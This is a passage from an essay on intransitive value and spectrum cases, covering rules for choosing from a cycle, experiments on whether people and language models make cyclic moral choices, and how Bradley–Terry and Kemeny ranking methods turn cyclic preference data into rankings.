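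Only opponents of transitivity can say that there is no fact about which option is best, and Horta doesn't consider that a solution. In *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, he concludes that spectrum cases therefore pose a weaker challenge to transitivity.

He is right that giving up transitivity doesn't make the choice easier. But if both sides can give the same answers, someone who believes in cycles can also make a choice. A defender of transitivity who chooses P4 as the best life must deny that P3 is better. Someone who believes in cycles can choose P4 and still say that P3 is better, though she then has to explain why that isn't a reason to choose P3.

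### Rules for choosing from a cycle

The simplest rule lets her choose any member of the cycle. Rachels accepts this when nothing about the options favours one of them. He says all the choices are then equally wise, although the options are not equally good. Gustafsson describes a stricter rule, which forbids an option X if some other option Y is better than X and better than everything X is better than. In the job example, this rules out A with a dollar less but allows A, B and C. Among the five lives, it rules out P3 and P4, because P2 is better than both and better than everything they are better than. But it allows P1, so neither rule forbids choosing the year of torture.

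Rachels suggests that we may have a special reason to avoid an option whose pain is much greater than the pain in some other available option. That would rule out P1, because P5 is available. The other four lives form a ranking with P2 at the top, so she would choose three years of pain at intensity 8, which is still close to torture. If a difference of four points counts as "much greater", P2 and P3 drop out too, and she would choose P4. The suggestion gives a sensible answer only if she puts the threshold in the right place, and she can't work out where that is from her pairwise judgments.

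Handfield discusses Carlson's rule for Quinn's self-torturer, which is that the man should choose the latest setting he prefers to every earlier one. We can apply the rule to the five lives by listing them so that each is better than the one before. The rule selects P2 if the list starts with P5 (P5, P4, P3, P2, P1), but P5 if it starts with P1 (P1, P5, P4, P3, P2). Carlson thinks setting 0 is the natural starting point for the self-torturer. Handfield can see no reason for this except that the man begins there. That reason doesn't apply to someone choosing between the five lives, who doesn't begin with any of them.

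She could also choose the life whose worst defeat is smallest. This requires some measure of how much better one life is than another, such as the most she would pay to swap. Suppose she would pay up to $40,000 to have P1 rather than P2, $30,000 for P2 rather than P3, $20,000 for P3 rather than P4, $10,000 for P4 rather than P5, and $90,000 for P5 rather than P1. In these five comparisons, P5 has the smallest defeat, $10,000 against P4, so she chooses P5.

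This fits the intuition that the case against torture is the strongest in the cycle. But the result can change when she considers the other five pairs. P3, P4 and P5 each lose to at least two lives. If each has a defeat worth $50,000 or more, the rule selects P2, whose only defeat is worth $40,000.

Finally, she could set the pairwise judgments aside and choose one after looking at all five lives together. Handfield recommends testing people both with choices between pairs and with a free choice from the whole series, because each gives information the other doesn't. A fresh judgment may well be the most sensible way to make a single important decision. It is less useful as a general method, because removing one option might change the answer, so each set of options might need its own judgment. Five lives can form 26 sets of two or more, and Rachels's 26 lives can form more than 67 million.

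### Whether it matters in practice

In a published version of his argument, which Knapp quotes, Rachels claims that abandoning transitivity "has few practical implications". Exceptions are rare, so people can keep using transitivity as a rule of thumb. In his dissertation he adds that someone who wanted to avoid the principle altogether would have to compare A with C directly, even after judging A better than B and B better than C.

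This is plausible for a person choosing between two jobs, who can compare them directly, but less so for an institution that has to rank many cases. A waiting list of 50 families contains 49 adjacent pairs but 1,225 pairs in all. If the housing officer can rely on transitivity, she can check the whole list by comparing only adjacent families. If she can't, the list may still place one family above another that she would house first, even when every adjacent pair looks right.

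The exceptions can also arise in ordinary cases, without lives of 10^50 years. Knapp defends transitivity, but he thinks we should not dismiss the puzzle as a curiosity about absurdly long lives, because everyday decisions involve similar trade-offs. Many people would accept a policy that departs a little from merit to make a distribution more equal, but they would reject an unjust policy. A government that makes such changes one at a time could approve every step and end up with a policy it would have rejected at the start. The housing officer's cycle requires only three families and a difference of two points. Rachels may be right that such cases are rare, but he doesn't estimate how often they occur.

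## Whether people and language models make cyclic moral choices

To measure how often people's choices form cycles, experimenters ask them to choose between pairs of options and check whether the choices fit a ranking. In one experiment on health care, two in five participants made cyclic choices. In another, on moral wrongs, the choices of all 28 participants fitted a ranking. The results differ partly because the options differed, and partly because it is hard to tell a cyclic preference from an ordinary mistake.

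### Why one observed cycle proves little

Suppose the housing officer has decided to rank the families by need alone, which puts the Carters first, the Baileys second and the Allens third. She works in a hurry, so each time she compares two families she has only an 80 per cent chance of picking the one she ranks higher. A mistake on one pair doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

Her three choices can form a cycle in two ways. She may get both neighbouring pairs right but pick the Allens over the Carters, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Or she may get both neighbouring pairs wrong but correctly pick the Carters over the Allens, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. These add up to 0.16, so a person with a consistent ranking would produce a cycle 16 per cent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do so only 25 per cent of the time.

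Longer lists make accidental cycles more common. A list of five options contains ten groups of three, so at the same error rate a person would produce 1.6 three-way cycles on average.

If the officer compares each pair three times and we count the family she picks more often, the chance of a cycle falls to about 9 per cent. With twenty repetitions it is well below 1 per cent. Both figures assume that she has one fixed ranking and sometimes slips. If her ranking instead changes from one day to the next, repeating the question would not remove that variation.

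### Three tests for a ranking

The most common test is weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least half the time. This fits the idea that she has a single ranking and follows it more often than not. The test is lenient because she could pass by following her ranking in only 51 per cent of her choices on every pair. A strict-error version requires a much higher rate, for example at least 90 per cent.

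A person can fail both tests without having a cyclic preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. But on any given day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences that day cannot form a cycle. The example has the same structure as Condorcet's voting example, with days of the week in place of voters.

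A random utility model allows for people like the professor. It assumes that each choice follows a transitive ranking, which may vary from choice to choice. The model still rules out some patterns. Suppose another professor picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. At least 80 per cent of her rankings must put A above B and B above C, so she must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If she does so only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain her choices. In general, the sum of the first two proportions minus the third cannot exceed 1.

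The tests can therefore disagree in either direction, as some invented percentages show.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 90% on every pair | Random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 99 | 99 | 91 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 90 | 90 | 70 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
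| 80 | 80 | 20 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row matters for the language models discussed below. Someone who follows one ranking almost perfectly can still fail the random utility test, because the test requires the third percentage to be close to 100 when the other two are.

### How ignoring small differences produces cycles

The best-known experiment on cyclic choice started from a rule much like the housing officer's. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky imagined an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. Otherwise, the employer hires the one with the higher score. These choices can form a cycle, as the housing officer's did.

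To test whether people choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. In each later gamble, the prize was 25 cents smaller and the chance of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

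Tversky tested eighteen Harvard students in a preliminary session and invited back the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weeks, each compared every pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five by a statistically significant margin, and every violation was in the direction Tversky had predicted. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75 per cent of the time, and in each of the other neighbouring pairs he chose the gamble with the larger prize at least 80 per cent of the time. But he chose the first gamble over the last only 15 per cent of the time.

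Another student said afterwards that he picked the higher prize when two gambles differed little and the better chance when they differed a lot. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment does not show how common cycles are. He wanted to know only whether he could produce reliable cycles. The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate session with 36 new students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did so when he roughly doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 when he shrank the gaps between prizes.

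Regenwetter and colleagues dispute even the narrower conclusion, objecting that a person can fail weak stochastic transitivity without ever having had a cyclic preference, as the example of the professor shows. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies using the random utility model, and they conclude that violations occur about as often as chance would produce them. For example, the student who chose the first gamble over the last only 15 per cent of the time chose the first over the fourth 45 per cent of the time and the fourth over the last 85 per cent of the time. Since 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 is 1.15, his choices exceed the limit of 1, but with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size could easily be due to chance.

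Later work suggests that people can still choose in cycles when the options are chosen to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a paradox about which of two lotteries is likelier to pay more. Three invented lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes, illustrate the paradox. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes. The second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Someone who always picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, as with Muñoz's majority rule for depth, elegance and funniness. Butler and Pogrebna report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choice over their lotteries,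 even after they allow for transitive explanations that involve chance.

### Choosing whom to treat

Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2019), in *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements*, tested whether the pattern seen in gambles for small prizes also appears in moral choices about other people's health. Participants in London chose which of two groups of patients Britain's National Health Service should treat. Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to full health for the rest of a normal lifespan. The experimenters described the patients' health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health) and told participants that a gain of a given size does a person the same amount of good wherever on the scale it starts.

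Five of the options formed a series.

| Option | Health without treatment | Gain per person | People treated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

Each group in the table is smaller and sicker than the one above it, and treating it does slightly more good in total. The researchers expected many people to use what they call the similarity heuristic. When two options look alike on one dimension and different on the other, a person using this rule decides only by the dimension that differs. The gains in A and B look alike (0.05 and 0.09) but the numbers of people do not (48 and 27), so the rule favours A. A and E differ plainly on both dimensions, so the rule gives no answer, and the researchers expected most people to help E, the sicker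 group.

The researchers recruited 82 people, mostly students, and excluded three who had repeatedly picked an option that was worse in every respect. Everyone faced 16 choices three times each, in random order. Of the remaining 79 people, 58 per cent usually chose A over B. Small majorities also chose B over C and C over D. But only 42 per cent chose A over C, and only 23 per cent chose A over E. Between the neighbouring options D and E, however, 62 per cent chose E. The researchers attribute this to 15 and 12 people also looking alike, so that the heuristic no longer favours the larger group.

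About 60 per cent of participants made no cyclic choices. Another 35 per cent made cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and 5 per cent made other cycles. This imbalance is good evidence that carelessness alone did not produce the cycles, though not quite for the reason Voorhoeve and colleagues give. They argue that careless slips would have produced both kinds equally often, but slips by someone with a ranking tend to produce cycles in one direction. In the hurried housing officer's case, one direction was four times as likely as the other. A participant who ranked the larger groups first would mostly slip into the predicted kind of cycle, and one who ranked the sicker groups first would mostly slip into the opposite kind. Far more participants consistently favoured the sicker group than the larger one, so carelessness should have produced more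 cycles of the opposite kind than of the predicted kind.

Other evidence points the same way. The researchers matched each person's choices to the rule that predicted them best.

| Rule | Share of participants it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Similarity heuristic | 41.8% |
| Always help the worse off | 35.4% |
| Always help the greater number | 12.7% |
| Maximise the total gain | 5.1% |
| Tie between the worse off and the total gain | 5.1% |

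The comparison favours the heuristic, because the researchers allowed two versions of it to reflect that people may differ over what looks similar. When they held everyone to the same version, its share fell only to 36.7 per cent. Participants also explained some of their choices in writing, and about 40 per cent justified their choice between A and B by pointing to the similar health gains. One noted that A would help 21 more people and that the problems differed in severity by only 0.04.

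The group's majority choices also formed cycles, but these cycles are weaker evidence. A majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If we treat the group's percentages as one person's choices and apply the random utility test, 0.58 + 0.54 − 0.42 is 0.70, below the limit of 1. Every other group of three options in the series also passes. A population whose members all had transitive rankings could therefore have produced the same totals. Only the individual choices show that many members did not have such rankings. The totals still have a clear winner, because a majority preferred E to each of the other four options.

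### Whether such choices reveal moral values

Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that judgments produced by the similarity heuristic are untrustworthy. Their argument rests on more than transitivity. They built the series so that choosing A over B helps people who are already healthier and does less good in total, so none of the standard theories of distributive justice supports A. Utilitarians, who want the largest total gain, would choose B, as would people who give priority to the worse off and people who want both more well-being and less inequality.

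Choosing A over B also fits poorly with how the same people answered another question, in which they could raise either 50 people from 0.80 to full health or 10 people from 0.05 to full health. The larger group offered the larger total gain, but 86 per cent chose the ten who were worse off. Almost half of all participants chose both A and the worse-off ten. They gave up some total benefit to help the better off when they chose A, but to help the worse off when they chose the ten.

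Few participants maximised the total even when the sums were easy, so mistakes in comparing close totals, such as 48 × 0.05 and 27 × 0.09, would not fully explain their choices. The layout may have mattered more. The screen showed the number of patients in much larger type than their health, which could have led people to overlook small differences in health. The researchers reply that health strongly influenced choices where it differed clearly. Still, the layout may help to explain why A and B looked alike, and the researchers accept that how similar the options seem depends on how they are presented.

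They extend their conclusion to spectrum arguments, suggesting that Quinn's self-torturer, Rachels's headaches and Temkin's examples all lead people to ignore small differences in pain, so the resulting intuitions are unreliable. This would cast doubt on the judgments about adjacent cases, whereas Norcross's point about large numbers was meant to discredit the judgment comparing the endpoints.

The extension is less convincing than the original argument. In the experiment, the heuristic produced an answer that every standard theory rejects. In the five-life example, it would favour P1 over P2 because the pains are similar in intensity but the durations differ, and simply adding up the pain would give the same verdict. Since a crude method can give a correct answer, a critic would need an independent reason to think that three years of pain at intensity 8 are no worse than one year at intensity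 10 to show that the judgment about P1 and P2 is wrong. The experiment does make it more plausible that people could sincerely hold all five judgments about the lives even if value has no cycles.

### Evidence that moral choices are orderly

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2024), a study by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, found much more orderly choices. Its 28 participants judged pairs of wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Each participant's choices were consistent with a single ranking followed imperfectly, and also with a random utility model, in which a person's moral preferences are transitive but uncertain. The single-ranking model performed poorly when it allowed few errors. In a statistical comparison of the models, the random utility model had the most support.

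These findings are consistent with the health-care experiment. Voorhoeve and colleagues chose their options so that neighbouring ones would differ only slightly on one dimension, and people could ignore the difference. A set of wrongs against fairness, loyalty and other principles has no such small differences built in. Together, the two studies suggest that cycles are common in trade-offs built from small steps and rare elsewhere, though 28 people are too few to rule out a minority with cyclic preferences.

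*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment on whether people make consistent compromises between moral values. Its 1,745 participants considered a dilemma about ending a war. One side is certain to win, but it can bomb civilians to force an earlier surrender, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, six million soldiers are at risk, and every million civilians killed saves two million of them. Participants could choose no civilian deaths and six million dead soldiers, three million civilian deaths and no dead soldiers, or one of two compromises in between. They judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers, then judged them all again with a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

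The researchers checked the choices against a standard from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if someone's choices show that she finds one outcome at least as right as another, no later choice may show that she finds the second more right. The standard also covers comparisons implied by a chain of choices, so cyclic preferences can violate it. Simulated participants who chose at random violated it 61 times in a typical set of 21 scenarios. Depending on the version of the story, 71 to 78 per cent of real participants never violated it.

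Some people can pass this test without weighing civilians against soldiers, because they always spare the civilians or always save the soldiers. But 71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once. Of those who compromised in a given version, about 60 per cent never violated the standard. In a simulation of people who were consistent except for one random mistake each, only about 38 per cent had no violations. Most of those who compromised must therefore have traded civilians against soldiers consistently.

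This is strong evidence that people can weigh two moral values consistently, but only indirect evidence about spectrum cases. Participants chose from a menu of outcomes that varied in the same two numbers, and the researchers did not set up pairs in which one difference looked negligible. Someone might choose consistently from such menus and still make cyclic judgments about P1 to P5.

The set of options on offer can also make moral choices inconsistent. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) tested whether adding an inferior third option would change people's moral choices. One question was about rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. One version adds a third plan with a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than A. The other adds a plan with a 25 per cent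 chance of saving 33 people, which is plainly worse than B. Nobody has a reason to choose the third plan in either version, so it should not affect the choice between A and B.

The 51 students in this experiment usually chose the same plan both times. But in roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the paired questions, they chose A when the third plan made A look good and B when it made B look good. Switches in the opposite direction were much rarer. Hao and Lewis also found reversals in other moral scenarios, including some without numbers, though the effect varied in size.

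A reversal of this kind violates the principle that a comparison between two options should not depend on what else is available, but it is not a cycle. Handfield was willing to give up that principle to keep transitivity. However, his proposal requires the extra option to make a moral difference, and a hurricane plan that nobody should choose seems to make none. The result also complicates his suggestion that people choose from a whole spectrum at once, because their answer might depend on which inferior options the spectrum includes.

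The series from A to E comes closest to testing a spectrum argument, since participants compared all ten pairs. Like Norcross's chain, it trades severity against numbers. But its health levels run only from 0.95 to 0.78, a much smaller range than from a mild headache to death. No participants in these experiments compared every pair in a series from torture to mild discomfort. In his lecture polls, Temkin asked only a general question about similar pains and one question comparing extremes. Testing every pair of Handfield's twelve experiences would take 66 comparisons, each repeated many times to distinguish stable cycles from wavering.

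### Testing language models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted Regenwetter's study of moral wrongs for five language models. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs against seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, the models had to say whether it is worse to cheat strangers at cards or to swerve a car to run over a squirrel.

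The researchers presented each model with six groups of seven wrongs, from more to less severe. Each group makes 21 pairs, and every pair appeared in both orders. Each of the five models therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then picking one. The prompt told the model to answer only "1" or "2", so the researchers could read the probabilities of those two answers directly and didn't need to repeat the questions. They then checked whether each set of probabilities fitted a single ranking, whether it fitted one at a threshold of 90 per cent on every pair, and whether it fitted a random utility model.

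| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking at 90% | Random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The models did much worse than the 28 people, who all passed the first and third tests, but the tests were stricter for the models. Researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so they reject a ranking only if the choices depart from it by more than chance would explain. They know a model's probabilities exactly, so a model can fail because it picks one option in a single pair 49 per cent of the time instead of 51. The random utility test is especially strict. If a model picks A over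 B and B over C with a probability of 99.9 per cent each, it must pick A over C at least 99.8 per cent of the time. A model that picked A over C 99 per cent of the time would fail, although its answers would almost never form a cycle.

The models' choices were also far from random. With seven options, there are 2,097,152 ways to answer the 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24 per cent) fit a ranking without ties. Random answers would almost never pass the first test, but the models passed it 60 per cent of the time.

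### When a ranking reflects the order of the question

A model can pass the test without weighing moral considerations. If every pair lists the seven wrongs in the same order, with physical care always before loyalty, for example, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfect ranking that follows the list. Reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

In the fifth group of wrongs, Gemini's choices ranked the violation of physical care as the worst and the violation of loyalty as the least bad. With the same pairs in reverse order, those two swapped places, and the order of the five wrongs between them was almost exactly reversed. Both sets of choices passed the test for a single ranking.

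Reversing the order changed the ranking, or which wrongs formed cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. But whether the choices fitted any single ranking changed in only 8 of the 30, and whether they fitted a random utility model changed in 5. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six groups. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments can also depend on the order of the questions, and they don't claim that the effect is larger in models.

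### What averaging can hide

Researchers often average a language model's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern in its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a random utility model, and only Llama 4 still failed. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, much like those of most people in the human study. Gemini passed the random utility test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed separately.

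Averaging a model's choices across sets of questions can hide cycles. Suppose a model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always picks the opposite in another. The choices in each set form a cycle, but the averages are 50 per cent for every pair, which a random utility model fits. Averaging cannot create a failure, because if every set passes the random utility test, their average must pass too.

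Averaging can also create a cycle, at least by the standard of weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of choices.

| Choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None: A over B, B over C, C over A |

The paper calls the orderly pattern in the averaged data an artefact and says that the averaged rankings match none of the models' separate sets. Its detailed results support the second claim for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as the one it produced in both orders for the fourth group of wrongs.

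Whether the averaged ranking is an illusion depends partly on what the researchers averaged over. Suppose a model judges one wrong to be worse than another 90 per cent of the time when that wrong comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average of 60 per cent cancels out the effect of position and may reveal a slight leaning that is hard to see in either order alone. Averaging over different descriptions is harder to defend, because a sensible judge could think that one breach of loyalty is worse than a certain unfair act and another is not. A person who asks a model to compare two wrongs gets its answer for only one order, so the averaged ranking may not predict that answer well.

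### Limits of the model tests

All of these results come from the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off, because Wasson and colleagues could not read the probabilities after a model had deliberated. They cite earlier work in which models that could elaborate before answering reached different conclusions, and they leave open whether deliberation would make choices more transitive. They queried the models between January and April 2026, using a single wording for the question, and left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide the necessary probabilities.

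The researchers used human ratings to decide which principle each described wrong violated and how severe it was, but didn't check whether the models agreed. Within a group, severity ratings sometimes differed by about a point on a five-point scale, and people rated violations of physical care as more serious than violations of loyalty in every group. A model that put physical care first might therefore have been responding to severity rather than to the principle. This affects how to interpret a model's ranking, but not whether its choices form a ranking.

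Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that language models' preferences become more transitive as the models get larger. The newer results neither confirm nor refute this, because Wasson's team tested one model from each of five developers and did not compare sizes. They do show why such a trend would need careful interpretation, since a model could appear more transitive because it weighs options more consistently, because it more rigidly follows the order in which the options are presented, or because the researchers averaged away its inconsistencies. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing smaller and larger models from the same family and testing each presentation order separately before averaging.

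## What a single-score model does to a cycle

If people's choices form a cycle, a single-score model trained on them will still produce a ranking or a tie. The result depends on how strongly people favour each option, and on which pairs the developer asks about and how often. With the five lives, the same opinions can lead one model to rank the year of torture last and another to rank it first.

### Why no scores fit

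If we go round a loop of options and add up the score differences, they always cancel. For three options,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

because each score is added once and subtracted once.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' scores equals the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of the share of people who choose the first option divided by the share who choose the second. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose A over B, 80 per cent choose B over C, and 80 per cent choose C over A. To match these choices, each of the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A would have to be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for a total of about 4.16. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

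The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Its average training penalty, or loss, is 0.693, the same as before it learned anything. A model that could predict 80 per cent for each pair would have a loss of 0.500. Neither collecting more choices nor using a larger neural network closes this gap, as long as the model gives each option one score.

A preference model scores an answer together with its prompt, so the cancellation applies only to options that answer the same prompt, such as which of three families should get a flat. If one prompt offers A or B and another offers A or C, the answer "A" can have a different score each time. This resembles Voorhoeve's proposal to treat "A when the alternative is B" as a separate option.

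Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. In one such method, direct preference optimisation, an answer's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that this method still converts comparisons into a score for each answer, so it has the same difficulty with cycles.

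### Fitting the five lives

Suppose 80 per cent of people choose the first life in each adjacent pair from P1 to P5 (P1 over P2, P2 over P3, and so on), and 90 per cent choose P5 over P1. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each of these five pairs and none for the other five.

Since all four adjacent pairs have the same percentages, the best fit puts the same gap, d, between each life's score and the next. P1's score then exceeds P5's by 4d. The loss is lowest when

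$$0.8 - \sigma(d) = \sigma(4d) - 0.1$$

where σ stands for the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability. The left side is how far the model underestimates the share who choose P1 over P2. The right side is how far it overestimates the share who choose P1 over P5, which is really 10 per cent.

The solution is a gap of about −0.08. Because the gap is negative, each life scores lower than the next, and the model ranks them P5, P4, P3, P2, P1 from highest to lowest. It predicts that 48 per cent of people choose P1 over P2 and that 42 per cent choose P1 over P5. The actual figures are 80 and 10 per cent, so both predictions are off by 32 points.

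The model keeps one endpoint judgment by reversing all four adjacent judgments, and it fits the choices badly. Its loss is 0.690, compared with 0.693 for equal scores and 0.465 for a model that could match every percentage.

The Bradley–Terry model gets a lower loss by being slightly wrong about which life most people choose in four pairs than by being extremely wrong about one. If it reversed only one adjacent judgment and its scores matched the other four percentages exactly, the gap on the remaining pair would have to cancel the other four gaps. The model would then predict that only 0.2 per cent of people make a choice that 80 per cent of them make. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it would rise to about 1.38.

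### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Now suppose the developer asks people to compare P5 with P1 only a tenth as often as each adjacent pair. People answer as before, but errors on the endpoint pair now count for a tenth as much. The best gap rises to about +0.91, and the ranking becomes P1, P2, P3, P4, P5.

| Choice | People who make it | Prediction, equal sampling | Prediction, endpoint pair sampled a tenth as often |
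|---|---|---|---|
| First life in each adjacent pair | 80% | 48% | 71% |
| P5 over P1 | 90% | 58% | 2.6% |

The second model keeps every adjacent judgment and almost completely discounts the endpoint judgment, although people agree on it more than on any other. All five scores are equal when the developer asks about the endpoint pair three-quarters as often as about each adjacent pair, and the ranking reverses as the frequency crosses that point. The developer's sampling plan therefore determines whether the model ranks a year of torture as the best or the worst of the five lives, even though people's judgments haven't changed.

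In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result behind this example. Training a Bradley–Terry model amounts to minimising the average mismatch between its predictions and people's choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores matches all the probabilities, the weights make no difference in the long run, because the model can reduce every mismatch to zero. If no set of scores matches them all, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

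*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the estimates in such cases as pulled toward the best transitive approximation. "Best" here means having the smallest average mismatch, so this approximation may not overrule the fewest people or get the most important comparison right.

Including the other five pairs changes the result again. Suppose choices on those pairs follow the eight-point rule used earlier, so that 80 per cent of people choose the life with less total pain. If the developer samples all ten pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the lives by the average share of people who choose each one across its four pairs. P2, which is three years of pain at intensity 8, comes first with 65 per cent, followed by P1 with 62.5, P3 with 50, P5 with 37.5 and P4 with 35. The model now ranks P2 above P1, although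 most people choose P1 over P2.

The way a developer produces the comparisons can rule out a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winning answer always comes from one source and the losing answer comes independently from another, some set of scores will fit the data exactly. For example, a developer might pair answers from a strong language model with answers from a weak one and label the strong model's answers as preferred. Such data could not contain a cycle, whatever people would have said about the same answers.

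Small differences between scores can have large effects when a developer uses the scores to train a language model. In the standard method that Raheja and Pochhi describe, developers reward high scores but penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

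Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to recommend each of the five lives, and β is 0.1. With the scores from equal sampling, it would recommend P5 about 56 per cent of the time and P1 about 2 per cent. With the scores from the dataset that rarely includes the endpoint pair, it would recommend P1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Overruling as few choices as possible

A developer who needs a ranking could instead look for the one that contradicts the fewest choices, called a Kemeny ranking after the mathematician John Kemeny. If the developer collects 100 choices on each of the original five pairs, reversing one adjacent judgment contradicts 150 of the 500 choices. Eighty of these are on the reversed pair, and the other 70 are minority choices on the other four pairs. Reversing only the endpoint judgment contradicts 170 choices. The Bradley–Terry ranking, which reverses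 all four adjacent judgments, contradicts 330.

The Kemeny method therefore reverses one adjacent judgment, but all four have the same support, so four rankings tie for first place. If one adjacent pair had been at 79 per cent instead of 80, the method would reverse that judgment, even though a difference of one choice in 100 could easily be due to chance.

Kemeny rankings also depend on sampling if the developer counts individual choices. If the endpoint pair has only ten choices, nine of them for P5, reversing that judgment contradicts 89 choices, while reversing an adjacent one contradicts 141, so the method keeps every adjacent judgment. It switches at the same point as the Bradley–Terry model, when the endpoint pair appears three-quarters as often as each adjacent pair. The developer could count percentages instead, so that the number of choices per pair wouldn't matter, but she would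 still have to decide which pairs to include.

The resulting rankings can be compared with the philosophical positions described earlier.

| Method and data | Ranking, from best to worst | Judgments reversed | Position with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, five pairs sampled equally | P5, P4, P3, P2, P1 | All four adjacent | Intensity counts for almost everything |
| Bradley–Terry, endpoint pair sampled a tenth as often | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | P5 over P1 | Mild pain adds up without limit |
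| Bradley–Terry, all ten pairs sampled equally | P2, P1, P3, P5, P4 | P1 over P2, P4 over P5, P5 over P1 | None of those discussed |
| Kemeny, five pairs sampled equally | Four tied rankings | One adjacent, unspecified | A line somewhere between severe and mild pain |
| Kemeny, endpoint pair sampled a tenth as often | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | P5 over P1 | Mild pain adds up without limit |
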